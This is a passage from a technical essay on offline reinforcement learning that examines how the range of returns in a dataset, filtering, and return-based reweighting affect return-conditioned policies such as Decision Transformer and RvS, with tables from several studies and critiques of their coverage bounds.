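|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.1 ± 8.2 | 60.2 ± 9.3 | 60.8 ± 7.0 |
| Medium-replay | 58.8 ± 9.0 | 60.5 ± 12.9 | 69.4 ± 10.0 |
| Medium-expert | 104.3 ± 1.0 | 98.0 ± 11.4 | 104.6 ± 0.7 |
| Average | 75.4 ± 6.1 | 72.9 ± 11.2 | 78.2 ± 5.9 |

Filtering lowered DT's average by 2.5 points, which Omori and colleagues take as a sign that DT can learn from poor trajectories as well as good ones. But results vary so much between seeds that the standard error of this difference is about 2.3 points. Filtered cloning's 2.8-point lead over ordinary DT is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.8. The clearest difference is the 5.3 points between filtered cloning and filtered DT, which can't be due to the range of returns because both learned from the same data.

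The largest drop was on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where DT's score fell from 93.7 to 78.2 and the standard deviation rose from 1 to 20. Filtering this dataset should leave only expert trajectories, with returns around 11,000, but the listed target is still 6,000. A target so far below any return in the training data could explain the drop. Filtering also removes 90% of the trajectories, leaving about 20 in HalfCheetah medium-replay.

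*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) made the same cut for RvS with dense rewards and ten seeds. The target was the expert's return, which is far above the best return in several of the datasets. The average score fell from 64.6 to 56.5, and HalfCheetah accounted for about 70 percent of the fall.

They then added a penalty that trains RvS to keep taking the actions recorded in high-return trajectories when the return input is raised above the dataset's maximum. With this penalty, filtering lowered the average only from 73.1 to 71.8. Most of the original drop seems to come from how RvS handles targets that are too high. Low-return data may still help RvS handle those targets, but with the penalty, RvS needs little of that data to score well.

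Omori and colleagues also used Robomimic's machine-generated data, in which 244 of 1,500 attempts at lifting a block and 716 of 3,900 attempts at moving a can succeeded. Their filter kept only the successes. Averaged across the two tasks, success rates were 45 percent for plain cloning, 86 for DT, 89 for filtered cloning and 91 for filtered DT. The last three are too close to rank, given standard deviations of 4 to 5 points. All four rates are the best reached during training, so they overstate each method's performance.

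Every trajectory that the filtered DT learned from had the same return, so its return input carried no information. It still did as well as the DT trained on everything. DT evidently doesn't need a range of returns to score well at one high target, provided that someone has already removed the failures. (The paper defines a success as a return of 1 but lists a target of 120, so it is unclear what target DT received.)

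### Whether the return is only a label

Omori and colleagues argue that DT's return input does little more than mark the good trajectories. Without this input, they reason, DT should learn roughly the same policy as behavior cloning if the current state, perhaps with a few recent steps, contains everything relevant to the next action. Adding the return lets DT distinguish the good trajectories, and setting a high target leads it to imitate them. Filtered cloning also imitates the good trajectories, but does so by discarding the rest.

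For returns of 0 and 1 that arrive at the last step, the ideal policies are identical. If the filter keeps returns of at least $c$, the ideal filtered clone is

$$P(a \mid s, G \ge c) = \sum_{g \ge c} P(g \mid s, G \ge c)\,\pi^*(a \mid s,g),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal return-conditioned policy. The clone is a weighted average of the policies for all the returns that pass the filter. When the only such return is 1, the average reduces to $\pi^*(a \mid s,1)$, which is what DT should learn for a target of 1.

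Bhargava and colleagues' DT averaged 77.5 on dense D4RL data and 76.6 on the sparsified version, where the return-to-go stays constant until the end of the trajectory. One label for the whole trajectory was evidently enough for a high score, although the return-to-go in dense data changes at every step and could in principle give DT more information.

This argument assumes that DT responds to its return input. If DT ignored that input, it should imitate the failures too and score about as badly as plain cloning. On Robomimic, DT without history succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for plain cloning. Omori and colleagues' results are therefore a reason not to use DT to maximise a score, but they don't suggest that DT ignores its target.

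The main reply is that filtering produces one policy, while conditioning is meant to produce many. Yang and Zhang describe an ideal DT as a family of policies $\{\pi_z\}$, one for each target $z$. A user who wants a robot to run at half speed could choose a lower target, but a policy cloned from the fastest runs has no such setting. This is an advantage only if the policies differ, which tests at a single target can't show.

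A method can score higher by responding less to its target. Yang and Zhang note that some DT variants use a value function to push every action towards the highest value. These variants score well but tend to earn high returns whatever return the user requests.

Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they varied the target return on Walker2d. On all three datasets, DT kept its score at targets above the best recorded return, while RvS's score fell sharply on medium-replay. They suspected that DT's attention mechanism was ignoring the unfamiliar returns. When they merged each return with its state into a single input, the achieved return followed the target much more closely but degraded quickly at unfamiliar targets. The original DT's robustness may come partly from responding only weakly to the target.

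Low-return trajectories can also improve the score at a high target. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) points out that DT, unlike a model trained only on the best responses, learns to distinguish different returns. Both models still need high-return examples.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, found that low-return data helped DT on Atari. They trained one transformer on 41 games, using data from every stage of another agent's learning. Keeping only the top 10 percent of the data improved cloning, but DT did better with all the data and beat the filtered clone. Their clone was the same transformer without the return, so the comparison is fairer than most, although it rests on one training run. At each step, their DT predicts which returns are plausible and samples a high one instead of following a user's target.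 This avoids unfamiliar targets, which could be why the low-return data helped more here than on D4RL.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the range of returns while keeping the amount of data and the states it covers the same, then sweep the target. No published study appears to have done all of this. The closest ones each leave something out:

| Study | What changes in the data | Same amount of data | Same states | Target sweep |
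|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues | Best or worst X% | No | No | No |
| Omori and colleagues | Top 10% only | No | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Top 10% only | No | No | Yes |
| Pei and colleagues | Best trajectories removed | No | No | Yes |
| *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* | Shares of expert, random and noisy data | Probably | No | For some mixtures |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues' random walk | Rewards only | Yes | Yes | No |

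In the traffic-light study, removing the random episodes raised the travel time at the lowest target from 138.2 to 157.8 seconds and hardly changed it at the highest. The difference in travel time between the two targets therefore grew, even though the data had lost their worst returns. But the random episodes also covered states that the other episodes may not have, so the change could come from losing those returns or from losing those states.

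It is fairly easy to match the amount of data in a dataset with a narrow range of returns to one with a wide range. *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* divided walker trajectories into 40 bins by return and drew a subsample with a wider distribution of returns. An experimenter could use such bins to draw two samples of the same size, one from a few neighbouring bins and one from all of them. Keeping the states the same is harder, because a robot that earns a high return by running fast visits different states from one that walks.

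One solution is to restart the simulator from the same states many times. Suppose an experimenter picks 1,000 states and, for each dataset, records ten short runs from every state. The ten runs use different actions but earn similar returns in the narrow dataset, while their returns differ greatly in the wide one. Both datasets then have the same size and starting states. The runs will still go on to reach different states, so the experimenter should keep them short and measure the remaining difference in coverage.

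A second version could apply the shuffling suggested earlier to a growing share of the trajectories. The states, the actions and the overall distribution of returns would stay the same, but the returns would become less predictive of the actions. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of having a wide range of returns from the effect of having returns that predict the actions.

The experimenter should first give each policy the same recorded states, vary only the target return, and measure how much its action probabilities change. Running full episodes at each target would then show how closely the achieved returns follow the target. A copy of the network without the return input would provide a baseline score, and comparing versions with and without a history would test whether memory weakens the policy's response to the target.

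Policies trained on narrow and wide ranges of returns are most informative to compare on targets that occur in both datasets. A policy trained on returns between 45 and 55 has no data on a target of 90, so its failure there would be unsurprising. If it responds to targets of 45 and 55 as strongly as a policy trained on returns from 0 to 100, a wider range mainly adds targets the policy can learn. If it responds less strongly, the extra returns must also help the network learn to use the target within the narrow range.

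## Giving rare returns more weight in training

Filtering gives every low-return trajectory a weight of zero. A less drastic option is to keep the whole dataset but sample the rare, high-return trajectories more often during training. This can help a network learn what the data contain, but it can't add information that the data lack.

### What weights can and can't change

Suppose training samples each trajectory in proportion to a positive weight $w(G)$ that depends only on its total return $G$. Let $P(s,a,G)$ be the original share of examples with state $s$, action $a$ and total return $G$. After weighting, the ideal policy for that state and return is

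$$P_w(a \mid s,G) = \frac{w(G)\,P(s,a,G)}{\sum_{a'} w(G)\,P(s,a',G)} = P(a \mid s,G).$$

Giving rare returns more weight doesn't change the proportion of each action among examples with the same return, because those examples all have the same weight. In an earlier example, 140 attempts earned nothing, and 95 of them had used the good action. Sampling all 140 ten times as often gives 950 out of 1,400, which is still 68 percent. If no attempt earned the target return, there are no examples of it to weight.

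Weighting the trajectories changes how much the network can lower its loss by using the return. Suppose the return reliably identifies which of two actions was taken, and the good action makes up only 1 percent of the examples in a state. Using the return then lowers the log-loss by 0.056 nats. If the good trajectories get a weight of 99, the two actions become equally common and the reduction rises to 0.693 nats. With a weight of 9,801, the good action makes up 99 percent of the weighted examples and the reduction falls back to 0.056 nats, so too much weight on high returns can limit the benefit of using the return as much as too little does.

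Weighting doesn't remove luck either. If a tenth of the trajectories that earned the target needed luck, a tenth still do after weighting, and the ideal policy earns the same return as before. This is true even though the coverage theorem divides the error from luck by the coverage of the target, which makes it seem that raising the coverage would shrink the error.

Weighting trajectories by total return can change which action a policy takes for a given return-to-go if the policy can't see the rewards already earned. Suppose two drivers reach the same junction and each earns 5 afterwards. One had already earned 10 and turns left, while the other had earned nothing and turns right. With equal weights, a policy that sees only the junction and a return-to-go of 5 turns left half the time. If training samples the first driver nine times as often because of the higher total return, the policy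 turns left 90 percent of the time. This can happen with RvS, and with DT when the earlier rewards are too old to appear in its history. The change doesn't affect the return if both turns reliably earn 5, but it would improve the policy if the right turn earned 5 only by luck.

### Weighted sampling and a penalty for extreme targets

Nguyen and colleagues combined weighting with the penalty for high targets mentioned in the discussion of filtering. They wanted to use one target, the expert's return, for every dataset from the same simulated robot, without tuning it in the environment. With that target, plain RvS scored 16.2 on HalfCheetah medium and −0.4 on HalfCheetah medium-replay, where filtered cloning scores 42.5 and 40.6. The expert's return is far above any return in those two datasets. RvS didn't collapse on Hopper, where the highest returns in the data are about equal to the expert's.

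Their sampling procedure divides the trajectories into 20 bins by return, picks a bin, then picks a trajectory at random from that bin. The probability of picking bin $b$ is

$$P(b) \;\propto\; \frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^\star-\bar r_b}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $f_b$ is the bin's share of the trajectories, $\bar r_b$ is its average return and $r^\star$ is the best return in the dataset. The exponential gives more weight to bins with high returns. The fraction reduces the weight of nearly empty bins, so that a single exceptional trajectory doesn't dominate training. In the paper, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $\kappa$ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile.

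The table applies the formula to an invented dataset of 1,000 trajectories with only three bins, a best return of 100 and a 90th-percentile return of 60.

| Average return in the bin | Trajectories | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 90% | 13% |
| 70 | 90 | 9% | 41% |
| 98 | 10 | 1% | 46% |

Each trajectory in the top bin now appears about 320 times as often as one in the bottom bin. Unlike filtering, reweighting keeps the low returns, and it balances the three groups more evenly. The entropy of the bins, which limits how much knowing the bin can lower the loss, rises from 0.36 to 0.99 nats.

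The price is noise. Ten trajectories supply almost half of the training examples, so an average over the weighted data is about as noisy as one over 43 equally weighted trajectories. Nguyen and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how far the training gradient is from the ideal one:

$$C_1\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}\!\left[\frac{1}{N_r}\right] + C_2\,\frac{d_2(q\,\|\,p)}{|\mathcal D|} + C_3\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p^\star,q)^2.$$

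In this formula, $p$ is the original distribution of returns, $q$ is the weighted one, and $p^\star$ is an ideal distribution centred on the expert's return. $N_r$ is the number of trajectories with return $r$, and $|\mathcal D|$ is the size of the dataset. The first two terms grow when training relies on few trajectories or very uneven weights. The last term grows as $q$ moves away from the expert's return. Low-return trajectories help in this bound only by reducing noise, and the bound doesn't measure whether the policy can hit a low target.

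Weighting still leaves RvS with no examples above $r^\star$, so the penalty creates some. It takes each trajectory $\tau$ whose return $r_\tau$ is above the 95th percentile, adds a random amount $\varepsilon$ to its return-to-go $g_t$ at every step, and trains the policy to take the recorded actions anyway:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\!\left[\mathbb{1}[r_\tau > r_{95}]\;\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t}\Big(a_t-\pi\big(s_t,\tfrac{g_t+\varepsilon}{H-t+1}\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

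The smallest $\varepsilon$ raises the trajectory's return to $r^\star$, and the largest raises it 3,464 points further. On HalfCheetah medium, where the best return is 5,309, the raised returns reach at most about 8,800, well below the expert's 12,135. But RvS is conditioned on the average reward per remaining step. Adding the same $\varepsilon$ raises that average much more when few steps remain, so it reaches the test target only later in the trajectory.

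The penalty teaches the policy to act the same way for every target above the recorded range. This deliberately reduces target dependence, but only where the dataset has no examples to learn from. The penalty is applied only to the top 5 percent of trajectories. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to all trajectories or to the top half, RvS performed poorly on Walker2d medium-replay because it learned to respond to very high targets with the actions of poor trajectories.

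They ran each version of RvS with ten seeds on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. These are the average scores:

| Version of RvS | HalfCheetah | Hopper and Walker2d | All nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.1 | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| Weighting only | 24.1 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| Penalty only | 56.2 | 81.5 | 73.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 85.8 | 76.5 |

HalfCheetah, whose test target is far outside the data, accounts for about 92 percent of the improvement from the penalty alone, so most of that improvement isn't general. Weighting alone didn't help on average, which makes sense if the main problem was the distant target, since weighting can't change which returns the data contains. Once the penalty had dealt with that problem, weighting added 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9.

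A simpler fix would be to cap the target at the best recorded return, but the target that worked best for RvS varied. On Walker2d medium, it was 0.8 times that return.

DT already handled high targets, so its results are a cleaner test of weighting. Its average rose from 66.7 to 71.9, apparently with weighting alone. The gain was 10.0 points on medium-replay, 4.9 on medium-expert and 0.7 on medium. Weighting should help most where good trajectories exist but are rare, and medium-replay fits this description best.

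On AntMaze, a target of 1 is always within the recorded range. Weighting raised RvS's success rate from 0 to 26 percent on the medium "play" maze and from 1 to 24 percent on the medium "diverse" maze, over three seeds. The penalty had no effect on either. The ideal policy for a target of 1 is essentially the same with or without the weights, so plain RvS must have failed to learn something its data contained.

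But this result may be due to filtering. By the counts given earlier, more than 10 percent of the trajectories in each dataset succeed, so the 90th percentile return is 1, the same as the best return, which makes $\kappa$ zero. Taken literally, the formula then gives the failures no weight, and RvS becomes behavioral cloning on only the successful trajectories.

### Two kinds of coverage in one bound

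Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a return-conditioned policy's performance depends on two kinds of return coverage. Expert-level coverage, $\alpha^*$, is the probability that the behaviour policy earns the optimal return from the starting state. Full-spectrum coverage, $\alpha_f$, is the probability that the behaviour policy earns the target return $f$ given to the return-conditioned policy.

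The name "full-spectrum coverage" is misleading because, for any one target, $\alpha_f$ is the ordinary return coverage of that target and doesn't measure spread. For example, a dataset in which every trajectory earns 50 has perfect full-spectrum coverage for a target of 50.

Their theorem keeps the assumptions of the 2022 coverage theorem and bounds the gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the ideal return-conditioned policy $\pi_f$:

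$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\alpha^*}+3\right)H^2\epsilon \;+\; \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+\frac{1}{\alpha^*}\right)H^2 C,$$

where $C$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is familiar from the earlier corollary. The new term doesn't contain $\epsilon$, so it remains even in a deterministic environment.

An extra term is necessary because a policy given a low target should earn a low return. In a deterministic environment, the ideal policy earns exactly its target, so the gap is the best return minus the target, no matter how common either return is. The new term replaces this difference with a much larger quantity.

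Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed $H$. If the target differs from the best return, the two coverages can't add up to more than 1, so $1/\alpha_f+1/\alpha^*$ is at least 4. With $H = 1{,}000$, the new term is at least 4,000,000 times $C$, so the bound can be informative only if $C$ is below 0.00025. If both returns have a coverage of 1 percent, $C$ must be below 0.000005. The theorem requires only that $C$ lie between 0 and 1, so at realistic horizons it guarantees nothing without a separate argument that $C$ is tiny.

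Their finite-data bound has the same weakness, because the terms with $C$ remain however much data there is. The argument for rebalancing therefore depends on the experiments.

### A penalty that works like a weight

The method starts by selecting a set $\mathcal D_e$ of near-optimal trajectories and cloning an expert policy $\pi_e$ from them. It then trains DT on the whole dataset, with an extra penalty on the selected trajectories:

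$$k\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal D_e}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t,g_t,\text{history})\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

Suppose the learned policy and the expert policy are normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $\mu_e$ and the same fixed variance $\xi$. The divergence between them is $\|\mu-\mu_e\|^2/2\xi$, and the ordinary log-loss on a recorded action $a$ is $\|\mu-a\|^2/2\xi$ plus a constant. If $\mu_e$ equals the recorded action, the two expressions differ only by that constant, so adding the penalty with weight $k$ has the same effect as counting each expert trajectory $1+k$ times, or twice when $k=1$.

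A cloned expert doesn't do that, though. It outputs the average expert action in each state, without seeing the return. Let $m(s,g)$ be the average action that expert trajectories took in state $s$ before earning $g$. Minimising the combined loss then gives

$$\mu(s,g) = \frac{m(s,g)+k\,\mu_e(s)}{1+k}.$$

With $k=1$, the penalty halves the difference between how the policy acts at two different expert-level returns, while ordinary weights would leave that difference unchanged. This hardly matters if the expert returns are all alike, but if they vary, the penalty makes the policy depend less on its target at the top of the range.

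The full method also adds value guidance from *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It trains a value function alongside the policy and subtracts $\eta\,Q(s,a)$ from the loss, which favours actions with higher estimated values in every state. Bai and colleagues call this implicit rebalancing, but unlike weights based on total return, it can change the ideal policy. It can also draw on a value function that combines parts of different trajectories.

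### How much comes from value guidance

The ablation compares eight versions of DT. "Range of actions" means that the policy outputs a probability distribution instead of a single action.

| Emphasis on expert data | Value guidance | Output | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DT) | No | Single action | 100.6 |
| Duplication | No | Range of actions | 103.7 |
| Penalty | No | Range of actions | 104.0 |
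| None | Yes | Single action | 105.6 |
| None | Yes | Range of actions | 104.1 |
| Duplication | Yes | Range of actions | 105.5 |
| Penalty | Yes | Single action | 106.1 |
| Penalty (full method) | Yes | Range of actions | 109.1 |

The scores are averages over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, almost certainly on medium-expert data. Plain DT's scores of 84.2, 109.5 and 108.2 are close to its medium-expert scores in the main results (86.8, 107.6 and 108.1) and far above its medium and medium-replay scores. Medium-expert data are a poor test of rebalancing because half of them already come from an expert.

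Value guidance alone provides 5.0 of the full method's 8.5-point gain over DT, or about 60 percent. The penalty's contribution is less clear. When combined with value guidance, it adds 5.0 points if the policy outputs a range of actions but only 0.5 if it outputs a single action. Without value guidance, the penalty and duplication score almost the same, as the equivalence predicts. With value guidance, the penalty scores 3.6 points higher than duplication. The penalty may also stop the value function from pulling the policy away from recorded actions, or the two versions may have given the expert data different weights.

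The main results suggest an even larger role for value guidance. In those results, the full method averages 106.7 on the medium-expert datasets rather than 109.1, and its lead over value guidance alone is 0.7 points rather than 3.5. Across all nine locomotion datasets, DT averages 76.2, value guidance alone 89.4 and the full method 91.2, so value guidance accounts for 88 percent of the full method's gain over DT. The remaining gain is largest on medium-replay, at 2.5 points, which is again where rebalancing should matter most.

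The full method looks better on four datasets of simulated hand tasks, including two for Pen. The average score rises from 40.5 for the baseline to 55.0 with value guidance alone and 72.6 with the full method, so value guidance provides less than half of the gain. The full method differs from value guidance alone in its type of output as well as its penalty, so not all of the remaining gain is due to rebalancing.

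### High scores or a full range

All of these experiments evaluate a policy by its score at a high target, which favours weights that rise with the return. Hong and colleagues show that, in a deterministic environment, the average return is highest when all the weight is on the single best trajectory. They therefore add a term for the entropy of the weights, which gives each trajectory a weight proportional to $\exp(G/T)$, where $G$ is the trajectory's return and $T$ sets the strength of the entropy term. A small $T$ selects only the best trajectories, while a large $T$ leaves the dataset nearly unchanged.

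The best weights for teaching a policy to follow its target would make the different returns about equally common in the states where they require different actions.

Whether balancing the returns conflicts with a high score depends on the dataset. In the invented dataset of 1,000 trajectories, high returns were rare, so giving them more weight served both goals. High returns are also rare in medium-replay data. Medium-expert data are already split equally between the two groups, so favouring high returns would make them less balanced. Raising the expert share to 90 percent would lower the entropy of the two groups from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, and with it the largest possible reduction in prediction loss from knowing the group.

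Nguyen and colleagues came close to giving every return equal weight in one setting, where they set $\kappa$ to the full range of returns. The exponential factor then varied only from 1 for the best trajectories to 0.37 for the worst. On Walker2d medium-expert, RvS did worse with this setting than with no weighting (both versions had the penalty), probably partly because equal weight for each bin gives a few unusual failures a lot of influence. This result shows that weighting returns more evenly can lower the score at a high target, but not whether it makes the policy follow lower targets more closely.

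The range matters more in safe control, because users may want to choose how much risk to accept. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a transformer that receives a target return and a target cost, where cost counts safety violations such as exceeding a speed limit. They prove a bound of the same form as the 2022 theorem, without the constant term, but it depends on how well the dataset covers the target return and target cost together. That coverage can be poor even when the dataset contains many high returns and many low costs, because hardly any trajectories may have both.

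They weight each trajectory by

$$W = \exp(aR)\;\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(b\,(c_{\text{lim}}-C)\big),$$

where $R$ is its return, $C$ is its cost, and $a$ and $b$ set how strongly each matters. The sigmoid falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the cost rises past the reference level $c_{\text{lim}}$. Since both totals have a matching target, the earlier argument applies here too. The weights don't change the ideal policy, except through rewards and costs that the policy can no longer see.

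An ablation on three tasks with speed limits compares training with and without the weighting. Both versions use value guidance and a cost penalty, so only the weighting differs. A cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Task | Return and cost without weighting | Return and cost with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.67, 0.76 | 0.68, 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.45 |
| Walker2d | 0.79, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.01 |

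Weighting cut the cost by about 40 percent on Swimmer and Hopper but hardly changed the return. So weighting can help a network learn a rare combination even when it adds little to the return.

They also removed trajectories from the data, which tests the whole method rather than weighting alone. Without the top 40 percent of trajectories by return, the full method's return fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on Hopper but barely changed on Walker2d. Removing the middle instead, so that only the top and bottom 20 percent remained, lowered it to 0.66 on Hopper. The plain transformer with return and cost targets fell much further, from 0.61 to 0.24. HalfCheetah was almost unaffected. The middle of the range evidently matters on some tasks even for the return achieved, although these datasets were also smaller.

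Each of these figures is an average over three cost limits. A policy that always drove cautiously could do well on that average without responding to its cost target.
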